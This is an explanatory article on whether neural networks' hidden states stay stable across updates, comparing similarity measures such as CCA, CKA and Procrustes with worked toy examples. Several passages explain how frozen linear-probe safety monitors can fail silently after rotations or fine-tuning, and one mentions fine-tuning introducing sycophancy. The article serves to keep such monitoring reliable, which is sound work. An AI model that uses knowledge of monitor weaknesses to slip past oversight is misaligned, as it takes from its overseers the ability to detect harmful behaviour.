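# Representational stability of neural networks across model updates

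## What does it mean for a network's internal states to stay the same after an update?

Representational stability is the extent to which a neural network's internal activity on given inputs stays the same after an update. Developers often compress trained networks to save money, train them further on new tasks, or replace them with successors. The outputs after such a change are easy to inspect, but the intermediate results the network computes to produce them are harder to compare, partly because "the same" can reasonably mean several things, and a network can stay the same in one sense but not in another.

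### Hidden states and reference inputs

Most networks are chains of layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, and each later layer transforms the previous layer's list until the last one produces the output. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) writes this as f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, where each f_l is one layer. The list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input is a hidden state. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. This space tends to have many dimensions. The models in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) have hidden states of roughly 2,048 to 4,096 numbers.

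Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the hidden state people usually study in a transformer is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a running sum. The model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the original vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. The stream's axes have no special meaning, because if one rotated the whole stream and adjusted every weight matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave as before.

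To compare an old and a new version of a network, researchers run the same set of reference inputs through both and record the hidden states at a chosen layer. With N inputs and D numbers per hidden state, the old version gives a matrix X with N rows and D columns, and the new version gives a matrix Y. Row 17 of X and row 17 of Y belong to the same input, but column 17 may mean different things in the two matrices. If the new network is wider or narrower than the old one, X and Y also have different numbers of columns.

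A transformer also has one vector per token at every layer, so researchers have to decide how to get one row per input from them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the vector at the last token of the prompt; averaging over tokens is another common choice. The choice of inputs matters at least as much. If a developer has fine-tuned a model on medical questions, using Wikipedia paragraphs as reference inputs would show whether the change has spread beyond medicine, but might miss a large change within it.

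Even an unchanged model can give slightly different numbers for the same prompt. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation in served language models to changes in this order, which depends on how many requests the server handles at once. It makes sense to measure this variation by comparing the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one.

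### Kinds of update

Roughly in order of how much they disrupt, the common updates are these:

1. Quantisation stores the weights (the network's trained numbers), and sometimes the hidden states too, with fewer bits each, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16.
2. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a compact correction to add to them.
3. Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and lets every weight move.
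4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights according to a score for the model's own outputs, where ordinary fine-tuning gives it example answers to imitate.
5. A new release replaces the model with a successor, which the developer may have trained from fresh random weights on different data.
6. A replaced module swaps one trained part, such as the image encoder that feeds a language model, and keeps the rest.
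7. A new architecture changes the number, width or type of the layers, so that a layer in the old network may have no obvious counterpart in the new one.

The order is only a rough guide. *RL's Razor* (2025) and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) report that reinforcement learning changed internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning did, which would swap two entries in the list.

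LoRA's place near the top also needs qualifying, because its small addition to the weights can have a large effect. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and training changes only B and A. With a rank (the width of B and the height of A) of 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 new numbers beside its 16.8 million old ones. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was. The rank limits the number of directions in which a layer's output can shift, but not how far it can move along them. In QLoRA, a common variant, the developer trains B and A on top of an already quantised model.

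The first four updates normally keep the architecture and the way the model splits text into tokens, so layer 12 before the update corresponds to layer 12 after it, and comparing X with Y is straightforward. The comparison may not be straightforward for a new release or the updates after it.

### Three levels of "same behaviour"

People often say that an update left a model's behaviour unchanged, and they can mean three quite different things by it.

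The weakest sense of "the same" is equal accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions of a classifier both score 98 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, with 20 errors each. If they give the same wrong answer on 5 questions, and each version's other 15 errors fall on questions the other version gets right, they disagree on 30 questions, or 3 percent of the test. The accuracy figures don't show this. If none of the errors overlapped, the disagreement would be 4 percent, which is the maximum because two models can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) states the general rule that disagreement, or "churn", is at most the sum of the two error rates, and that accuracy does not determine it.

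Weaker models can disagree on many inputs even when their accuracy is similar. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) shows that a 90-percent and a 91-percent accurate classifier can disagree on between 1 and 19 percent of inputs. Large disagreements also occur in practice. In a comparison of two quantisation methods in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but 17.66 percent of the items were right under one method and wrong under the other.

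*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many changes cancel out even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. According to the paper, the gap in probability between a model's top answer and its runner-up tends to be small where the model is wrong. A little noise from compression therefore changes wrong answers more readily than right ones, and a fair share of those wrong answers become correct.

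This suggests a stricter standard, that the model gives the same answer to each input. An even stricter standard is that it gives the same output probabilities. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 90 percent to 55 percent still has "yes" as its top answer, but its behaviour has changed, and users will notice if it samples answers in proportion to their probabilities. One way to measure the change is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is 0.35. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) found that across 802 compressed or perturbed models, the share of top answers that changed was close to the average total variation.

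If two versions of a network assign the same probabilities, they give the same answers, and if they give the same answers, they have the same accuracy. Neither implication holds in reverse. If their outputs differ, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But two networks can agree on every output and still have quite different hidden states, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

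### Linear probes

Two of the four senses of stability below depend on linear probes, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states from one layer, labels each according to some property of the input (such as whether a request is harmful), and trains a simple classifier on them without changing the network. For a yes-or-no property, the probe consists of a vector w and a constant b. It computes the score w·h + b for a hidden state h and classifies the input as having the property when the score passes a threshold. The score depends only on how far h lies along the direction of w, so moving h at right angles to w doesn't change it.

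Probes are attractive as monitors because they use hidden states the model has already computed to answer, so they need little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work contributed to the monitors now running on its Gemini models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses linear probes to catch harmful content while a model is writing its reply.

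A successful probe shows that a layer contains a property in a form that is easy to extract. In information theory, a later layer can never hold more information about the input than an earlier one. Yet Alain and Bengio's probes did better at deeper layers, because the network had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of its image file. The bytes hold at least as much information, but a person could not use them to recognize the lion and escape. In what follows, "information" always means information that a particular kind of reader, such as a linear classifier, can extract.

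### Four senses of stability

With X and Y in hand, an update can preserve four different things.

- Coordinate stability: the same input gives nearly the same vector before and after, so Y ≈ X.
- Geometric stability: the distances and angles among the inputs survive, though the vectors themselves may have moved. A rotation of the whole space has this property.
- Information stability: a newly trained reader, such as a fresh linear probe, can still extract the same distinctions from Y that one could extract from X.
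- Reader stability: a probe or later module that someone fitted to X before the update still works on Y, with no refitting.

A toy example shows how they can differ. A layer has two numbers per hidden state and processes four requests, two harmful and two harmless. The old probe classifies a request as harmful when the first number is positive.

| Request | Before | After a quarter turn | After a stretch |
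|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (2, 10) |
| Harmful B | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, −10) |
| Harmless C | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 10) |
| Harmless D | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−2, −10) |

The quarter turn preserves every distance and angle, and a new probe that uses the second number separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. The old probe now flags one harmful and one harmless request, which is no better than chance. Geometric and information stability therefore hold, but coordinate and reader stability fail. The stretch, which multiplies the second number by ten, preserves reader stability, since the old probe works as well as before. It breaks geometric stability, because request A's nearest neighbour used to be the other harmful request and is now harmless request C.

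Some kinds of stability imply others. If the vectors are exactly the same, everything else is too. If an old probe still works, the information it extracts must still be there, and a new probe of the same kind could find it. An exact rotation never destroys information, because a new probe can be rotated to match. Real updates meet these conditions only approximately, though, and a small distortion of the overall geometry can affect the very distinction somebody cares about.

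Reader stability is also a matter of degree. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests turned by up to 35 degrees in successor models, yet probes from the original models still ranked the requests about as well as before. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a vector turned by 35 degrees keeps about 82 percent of its length along the old direction, while one turned by 90 degrees keeps none. Ranking is a lenient test, however, because an update that added the same constant to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but might cause a probe with a fixed threshold to flag every request.

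### What a stability check is for

One reason to check for stability is to learn whether earlier findings about a model still hold. Interpretability researchers try to identify what parts of a hidden state represent, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a long learned dictionary. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) applies a single dictionary to a model before and after fine-tuning, on the grounds that an entry usually keeps its meaning. This assumes reader stability, with the whole dictionary as the reader. A more modest finding, such as that a certain layer separates true statements from false ones, needs only information stability.

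The question is more urgent for a company that trains a probe on one version of a model and keeps using it to monitor the next. The company is relying on what Duan calls an "implicit contract" that the representation will stay the same. It can diagnose a failure by comparing the frozen probe with one trained on the new version. If only the frozen probe fails, the new version still represents the distinction but does so differently, and the company can refit the probe or map the new hidden states back to the old ones. If both fail, a linear probe may no longer be able to find the distinction in that layer. How often monitors fail depends heavily on the kind of update.

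Researchers also compare internal states in the hope of catching changes that behavioural tests miss. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard evaluations cover what their designers thought to test. They can therefore miss an unexpected shift between two versions. For example, fine-tuning can introduce habits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) that show up only in certain contexts. Model diffing, which *Diff Mining* (2026) defines as the study of how a model's representations and internal circuitry change over fine-tuning, tries to find such changes without knowing the contexts in advance. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes versions that look for internal features present in one model and absent or altered in the other.

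These purposes conflict. Someone looking for new behaviour would want to ignore a pure rotation of the hidden states, since the rest of the network may have rotated to match, leaving its behaviour unchanged. But the same rotation could break a frozen monitor. Any score for the similarity of X and Y has to treat some differences as harmless, and a score suited to finding new behaviour can remain high even when the monitor no longer works.

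## How is the similarity of two sets of hidden states calculated?

A similarity measure takes the matrices X and Y and returns one number. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than thirty measures, which differ mainly in which transformations of the matrices leave the score unchanged. For example, a measure that is invariant to rotation gives the same score when Y is rotated, so it treats two representations that differ only by a rotation as identical.

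Most common similarity measures fall into three levels of invariance, based on which transformations of the hidden states leave the score unchanged. At the first level, almost any transformation changes the score. At the second, rotations and reflections leave the score unchanged, but uneven stretching changes it. At the third, the score stays the same under any invertible linear map, meaning any mixture of rotation, stretching and skewing that a matrix can perform and another matrix can undo.

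A small example is enough to distinguish them. X represents four inputs with two numbers each. R is X rotated by 90 degrees, and S is X with its first axis stretched by a factor of three.

| Input | X | R (quarter turn) | S (stretch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |

Every column here has a mean of zero. With real data, most of the measures below start by subtracting each column's mean, so they cannot detect an update that only adds the same vector to every hidden state.

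### Measures that ignore almost nothing

The simplest comparison is the distance ‖X − Y‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The quarter turn moves each of the four points by √2, so ‖X − R‖² = 4 × 2 = 8. The stretch moves two points by 2 and leaves the other two in place, so ‖X − S‖² = 2 × 4 = 8. The two updates are therefore equally large by this measure, even though one rotates the points and the other stretches them.

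Row-by-row cosine instead compares directions by computing xᵢ·yᵢ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖), the cosine of the angle between the old and new hidden states, for each input and averaging over inputs. For input 1 and the quarter turn, this is (1×0 + 0×1) / (1×1) = 0, and the other three inputs also give 0. For the stretch S, input 1 gives 3 / (1×3) = 1, and so do the others. S gets a perfect score partly because cosine ignores the length of each hidden state, and partly because all four points lie on an axis, so stretching doesn't change their direction. A point at (1, 1) would move to (3, 1), with a cosine of 4 / (√2 × √10), or about 0.89.

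Both measures test coordinate stability. They assume that column 17 means the same thing in X and Y, which is reasonable for a fine-tuned model and its parent but not for two networks trained from separate random starts, where the order of the neurons is arbitrary. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) describes a slightly more lenient measure, which first reorders the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as possible. For R, swapping the columns puts inputs 1 and 2 back in place but leaves inputs 3 and 4 with the wrong sign, so the squared distance is still 8.

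### Measures that ignore any invertible linear map

The argument for ignoring much more is that the next layer can undo the change. Suppose that layer multiplies the hidden states X by a weight matrix W. If an update replaces X with XA, for some invertible matrix A, and W with A⁻¹W, the product is still XAA⁻¹W = XW. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) argued on these grounds in *SVCCA* that a similarity measure should ignore A. They therefore used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s that nobody had yet used to compare deep networks.

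CCA finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as columns in the narrower representation. The similarity score is usually the mean of the resulting canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, each between 0 and 1.

For the quarter turn, the first column of X is (1, −1, 0, 0), which is also the second column of R, so ρ₁ = 1. The second column of X is the first column of R with its sign flipped, so ρ₂ = 1. For the stretch, the columns match up to a factor of 3, which does not affect correlation, so ρ₁ and ρ₂ are again 1, and CCA gives both updates a perfect score.

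Software usually gets the same answer by whitening, which multiplies X by (XᵀX)^(−1/2) so that the result varies equally in every direction. Each column of X has a sum of squares of 2, so whitening divides it by √2. The first column of S has a sum of squares of 18, so whitening divides it by √18. This removes the stretch, because 3/√18 = 1/√2.

This group of measures corresponds most closely to information stability. If Y = XA, then any linear probe w on the old hidden states has an exact equivalent A⁻¹w on the new ones. In practice, people train probes on limited data and usually penalise large weights, so a new probe may have trouble using a direction that has shrunk a thousandfold, even though the direction is still present.

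Plain CCA weights every direction equally, including directions that are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues found that for one fully connected layer of 512 neurons, in a network trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the best 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), therefore first reduces each representation to enough principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to account for 99 percent of its variance, then runs CCA on those components.

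Because of the trimming, SVCCA is not invariant to every invertible linear map. Suppose one version of X has its first axis stretched tenfold and another has its second axis stretched tenfold. CCA gives the pair a score of 1, since each is a linear map of the other. In each version, though, the stretched axis carries 200 of the 202 units of variance, just over 99 percent, so SVCCA drops the other axis. It then correlates (1, −1, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 1, −1) and returns 0.

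*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) tracks the individual correlations during training. Directions that settled early remained stable, but many others kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off, which suggests that they were not necessary for that performance. A plain mean gives these unstable directions full weight, so it makes networks look less similar than they are. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead uses a weighted mean of the correlations, Σ αᵢρᵢ. The weight αᵢ is proportional to Σⱼ |hᵢ·xⱼ|, where hᵢ is the i-th canonical direction as a unit-length vector over the inputs and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. Roughly, directions that contribute more to the original activations get more weight.

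Suppose a later update keeps the first column of S, (3, −3, 0, 0), and replaces the second, (0, 0, 1, −1), with something unrelated, (1, 1, −1, −1). The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The preserved direction contributes 4.24 to S and the lost one 1.41, which gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a PWCCA score of 0.75. Computing the weights from the new version instead gives contributions of 4.24 and 2 and a score of 0.68. Because PWCCA is asymmetric, anyone reporting it should say which version the weights came from. According to Klabunde and colleagues' survey, it also isn't invariant to rotation, because the weights depend on the individual neurons.

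A more basic problem affects every measure that ignores all invertible linear maps. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that such a measure cannot tell representations apart once they are at least as wide as the number of inputs and have full rank (no input's hidden state is a linear combination of the others). A weighted sum of that many columns can reproduce any pattern across the inputs, so CCA finds a perfect match between any two such representations. This can easily happen with language models. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a thousand prompts are far too few for plain CCA.

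Kornblith and colleagues also questioned the idea behind the invariance. Training is sensitive to linear maps, even though they may leave a finished network's function intact, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance. These high-variance directions are also similar in networks trained from different random starts. CCA gives the same score to two networks that agree only on their high-variance directions as to two that agree only on their low-variance ones, which seems undesirable.

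### Measures that ignore rotation

The alternative Kornblith and colleagues proposed avoids matching neurons at all. It asks whether the two networks agree on which inputs are alike. The matrix XXᵀ has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two hidden states. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) treats XXᵀ and YYᵀ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. An equivalent formula works with the neurons instead, which is cheaper when there are more inputs than neurons:

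CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

A rotation changes no dot products, so RRᵀ equals XXᵀ and the score is 1. For the stretch:

- YᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 36 + 4 = 40.
- XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, with norm √8 ≈ 2.83.
- YᵀY has 18 and 2, with norm √328 ≈ 18.11.
- CKA is therefore 40 / (2.83 × 18.11) ≈ 0.78.

Dividing by the two norms keeps a change of overall scale from affecting CKA, and centring does the same for a common shift. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, CKA could match corresponding layers of two networks trained from different random starts, while the CCA-based scores failed to do so. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. The name includes "kernel" because another similarity function can replace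 the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues tried one that gives more weight to small distances, found little difference in most experiments, and kept the linear version. For cases with fewer inputs than neurons, Klabunde and colleagues point to a bias-corrected estimate in their survey.

CKA is closely related to CCA. Both add up how much the principal directions of one representation overlap with those of the other, as *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows. CCA counts all directions equally, while CKA weights each by its variance. The update that replaced S's second column has a CCA score of 0.5 but a CKA of 324 / (18.11 × 18.44) ≈ 0.97, because the lost direction had so little variance.

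Orthogonal Procrustes distance, named after the innkeeper in Greek myth who made his guests fit the bed, aligns the representations and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

Here Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. No search is necessary, because the singular value decomposition of XᵀY gives the best Q directly, and d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2σ, where σ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. (Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space along its main directions.)

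For the quarter turn, ‖X‖² and ‖R‖² are both 4 and the singular values are 2 and 2, so d² = 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. For the stretch, ‖S‖² is 20 and the singular values are 6 and 2, so d² = 4 + 20 − 16 = 8. The raw distance depends on scale, so researchers often divide each matrix by its norm first. For the stretch, the singular values then add up to 8 / (2 × √20) ≈ 0.894, and d² = 2 − 2 × 0.894 ≈ 0.21.

CKA and Procrustes thus start from the same two numbers, 6 and 2. Procrustes adds them and CKA adds their squares, so CKA depends more heavily on the dominant directions. Procrustes also produces an explicit rotation, and applying it before computing row-by-row cosines gives the "aligned cosine". This measure comes from research on how word meanings change over time, and its advantage is that it shows which inputs moved.

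Neuroscientists had been comparing tables of similarities for about a decade before Kornblith and colleagues applied CKA to neural networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and co-workers introduced in 2008, computes the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each system and then correlates the two lists, usually by rank. It never needs to match a neuron in a monkey to a neuron in a human or a unit in a model. With Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity, the four points give six distances:

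| Pair | X and R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs 1 and 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Inputs 3 and 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Each of the four other pairs | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The quarter turn leaves the list unchanged, so the correlation is 1. After the stretch, one of the two pairs that were furthest apart is still the furthest apart, but the other is now the closest. These changes cancel, so the rank correlation is exactly 0, whereas CKA on the same data was 0.78. Even so, Kang and colleagues note that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA with an extra centring step. The choice of dissimilarity measure determines which transformations RSA ignores. Kriegeskorte originally used a measure based on the correlation between two hidden states across neurons, which a rotation can change.

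The last measure in this group discards the distances and keeps only which inputs are near each other. For each input, it takes the k nearest neighbours in X and in Y, and divides the number of neighbours the two sets share by the number that appear in either. The score is the average over inputs. With k = 2 and Euclidean distance, inputs 1 and 2 have inputs 3 and 4 as their neighbours in both X and S, so they score 1. Input 3 has inputs 1 and 2 as neighbours in X, but after the stretch its nearest neighbour is input 4, and inputs 1 and 2 tie for second. However the tie is broken, the sets share one input out of three. The same is true of input 4, so the average is (1 + 1 + ⅓ + ⅓) / 4 ≈ 0.67. If the neighbours were found with cosine instead, as in many papers, the score would be 1. *RL's Razor* describes a hybrid, CKNNA, which computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are mutual neighbours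 in both representations.

All of these measure geometric stability, but they emphasise different parts of the geometry. Neighbour overlap measures local structure, while CKA mostly reflects the broad layout of the data.

### When a score is not a distance

Researchers often turn CKA into a distance by subtracting it from 1. *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) does this to train a small model to imitate a large one. The distance is workable for that purpose, but 1 − CKA is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the distance between two points never exceed the sum of their distances to a third.

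Suppose the threefold stretch happens in two updates, first by a factor of 1.5 and then by a factor of 2. The value of 1 − CKA is 0.07 for the first update and 0.05 for the second. Between the original model and the final one it is 0.22, nearly twice the sum of the two steps. A developer who compared each release only with the one before would badly underestimate the total change.

Using the angle itself fixes this. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so taking its arccosine gives the angle, and angles between directions obey the triangle inequality. The two steps are then about 21 and 18 degrees, and the angle from start to finish is 39 degrees.

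Williams and colleagues checked how often such violations occur. They used one minus a correlation-type score to compare recordings from 48 regions of the mouse brain, and 17 of the 1,128 pairs of regions were involved in at least one violation. For the first layer of 2,000 image networks, the rate was about 10 percent of sampled pairs. The choice of distance also changed the tree that a hierarchical clustering algorithm produced for the brain regions. Williams and colleagues expected violations mainly among very similar representations, where the arccosine curve bends most. Successive versions of one model are likely to be in that range.

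They also gave a general recipe, called generalised shape metrics. One picks a way of preprocessing the representations and a set of permitted alignments, then measures the distance or angle that remains after the best alignment. The result is guaranteed to be a metric if the alignments preserve distances and form a group, meaning that one can undo any of them or chain two together without leaving the set. Permitting only reorderings of neurons gives the neuron-matching distance from earlier, and permitting all rotations gives Procrustes. Whitening first and then permitting rotations gives the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation, so CCA is Procrustes on whitened data.

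Whitening can also be partial. A setting α runs from 1, for no whitening, to 0, for full whitening. For X and S, the angle is about 27 degrees at α = 1, 20 degrees at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 0. The researcher therefore has to decide how much stretching should count as a difference and choose α accordingly. Lower values of α, which discount more of the stretching, also require more inputs for a stable estimate.

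### Choosing what to ignore

Here are the scores side by side.

| Measure | What it ignores | X and R | X and S | Sense of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | nothing | 8 | 8 | coordinate |
| Row-by-row cosine | length of each hidden state | 0 | 1 | coordinate |
| Squared Procrustes distance, unit norm | rotation, shift, overall scale | 0 | 0.21 | geometric |
| Linear CKA | rotation, shift, overall scale | 1 | 0.78 | geometric |
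| RSA (Euclidean, by rank) | rotation, shift, overall scale | 1 | 0 | geometric |
| Neighbour overlap (Euclidean, k = 2) | rotation, shift, overall scale | 1 | 0.67 | geometric |
| CCA | any invertible linear map, shift | 1 | 1 | information |

None of these answers is wrong, because whether S is "the same" as X depends on whether a threefold stretch matters, and we can't determine that from the data.

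Klabunde and colleagues' survey suggests that a measure should ignore exactly the transformations under which one would call the representations equivalent. For testing whether two networks work the same way, this suggests ignoring the transformations that leave the network's function unchanged, which depend on the architecture. The next layer can undo any invertible linear map, as Raghu and colleagues said, but the previous layer must also be able to produce the transformed states. A layer that ends by setting negative numbers to zero cannot output a rotated version that contains negative numbers. For such layers, the survey lists versions of Procrustes and CKA that ignore fewer transformations. In a transformer's residual stream, by contrast, it is natural to ignore rotation.

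The argument assumes that everything downstream adjusts to match, but a frozen probe doesn't. As with the harmful and harmless requests earlier, a probe that uses only the first number of each hidden state fails after the quarter turn, even though CKA, CCA and Procrustes all give that update a perfect score. After the stretch, the same probe ranks the inputs in the same order as before, although CKA has fallen to 0.78.

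Anyone who relies on a fixed reader therefore has reason to prefer a stricter measure. The survey makes a similar point about word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", because rotated versions of these should not be treated as equivalent. The problem is even clearer for a network's outputs, where a measure that ignores column order would treat a classifier that always answers "cat" as identical to one that always answers "dog".

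No measure in the table tests reader stability. Row-by-row cosine penalises movement at right angles to the probe's direction, even though such movement doesn't change the probe's output. A probe w is stable if its output on the new hidden states, Yw, is close to its output on the old ones, Xw, and that depends on w. Running the old probe on the new hidden states tests this directly.

Finding the best measure by experiment requires cases in which the true similarity is known. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that no general ground truth exists, so *ReSi*, their benchmark of 24 measures, uses six tests instead. Two check whether a measure tracks differences in the models' accuracy or individual predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of models that the researchers trained differently, for instance on true and on scrambled labels. One checks whether it rates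 layers further apart in a network as less similar. The tests are reasonable, but each assumes its own view of which differences count. The prediction tests also can't distinguish disagreements caused by the models' hidden states from those caused by the classifiers on top.

If an update keeps the layer's width, it may be more informative to measure the mismatch at all three levels than to choose one. This means computing the squared distance between X and Y as they stand, then after the best rotation, then after the best linear fit (ordinary regression, ideally tested on inputs not used in the fit). The three distances are 8, 0 and 0 for the quarter turn, and 8, 8 and 0 for the stretch. The drop from the first distance to the second shows how much of the change was rotation, the drop from the second to the third shows how much was stretching or skewing, and the third distance is the change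 that no linear map can undo.

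## Why can behaviour stay the same when the internal states change?

A layer's hidden states affect the network's output only through the weights that come after them. If an update changes the hidden states and the later weights change to compensate, the output stays the same. When the compensation is exact for every input, the change of weights is called a function-preserving transformation. Every ordinary network has some of these transformations, and which ones it has depends mainly on the operations between consecutive weight matrices.

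### Exact compensation

The simplest transformation reorders the neurons in a layer. If neurons 5 and 17 are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. But a probe trained before the swap now applies the weight it learned for neuron 5 to the activity of the original neuron 17.

Layers that use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, also permit rescaling. Tripling what goes into a ReLU triples what comes out, so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by three, divide its outgoing weights by three, and get the same output. Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, before and after this change to its first unit:

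| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights | diag(1, 1) | diag(3, 1) |
| Hidden state for input (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Readout weights | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Reader that fires when the first unit exceeds 2 | silent | fires |

The factors 3 and 1/3 cancel for every input, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two networks, yet the frozen reader now gives a different answer. The same threefold stretch lowered linear CKA to 0.78 in the earlier example, so a network can lose both reader stability and geometric stability without any change in its function. The information is still there, and a reader can be refitted to recover it; only its threshold needs to rise, to 6.

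When one linear layer feeds directly into another, the values passed between them can change much more freely. As in the argument for CCA, one can fold any invertible matrix Q into the first layer and Q⁻¹ into the second without changing the output. The two small matrices in LoRA are such a pair, so the 16 numbers passed between them in a rank-16 correction have no fixed meaning.

An activation function that acts on each neuron separately rules out most of these changes. Suppose we replace a ReLU neuron's input z₁ with z₁ + z₂. The original layer outputs (2, 0) whether (z₁, z₂) is (2, −1) or (2, −2), but the changed neuron outputs 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. No matrix applied after the original ReLU could separate these two inputs, because their hidden states were identical.

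Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices A are allowed for a given activation function σ. A is allowed if some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. With no activation function, any invertible A qualifies. ReLU allows only reorderings combined with positive rescalings, and sigmoid allows only reorderings. GELU, which many transformers use, allows at most reordering and rescaling, according to *Relative Representations* (2024).

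Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a five-layer image classifier. They applied either an allowed transformation or a random rotation just before one layer's ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. This training recovered much more of the lost accuracy after an allowed transformation than after a rotation.

### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

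A transformer's elementwise nonlinearities are inside its attention and feed-forward blocks. The residual stream that runs between the blocks has none, which is why Elhage and colleagues could say that its axes have no special meaning. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof.

The one operation that might cause trouble is the normalisation before each block. In its basic form, RMSNorm, it divides a vector by its length. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating: RMSNorm(xQ) = RMSNorm(x)Q. The rest of the proof follows the stream through the model:

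1. Multiply the token embeddings by Q, so that the stream starts as xQ instead of x.
2. Multiply each block's input weights by Qᵀ on the left. The block receives RMSNorm(x)Q, and the product QQᵀ cancels, so everything inside the block is the same as before.
3. Multiply each block's output weights by Q on the right. The block then adds a rotated result to a rotated stream, and the sum is the old sum, rotated.
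4. Multiply the final output matrix by Qᵀ on the left, which undoes the rotation.

Many models instead use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and rescales each axis separately. Neither step commutes with a rotation, but both are linear, so Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the preceding weights and the rescaling into the following ones, which leaves plain RMSNorm.

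*SliceGPT* (2024) compresses a model by rotating the residual stream so that its directions of greatest variance come first, then deleting the last few directions along with the matching rows and columns of the weights. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) also looks for rotations that make the weights easier to compress. Developers could therefore encounter rotated streams in practice. A probe w from the original model would have to be rotated to Qᵀw as well. Otherwise it could fail even before any directions are deleted.

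### How far hidden states can move in a two-layer network

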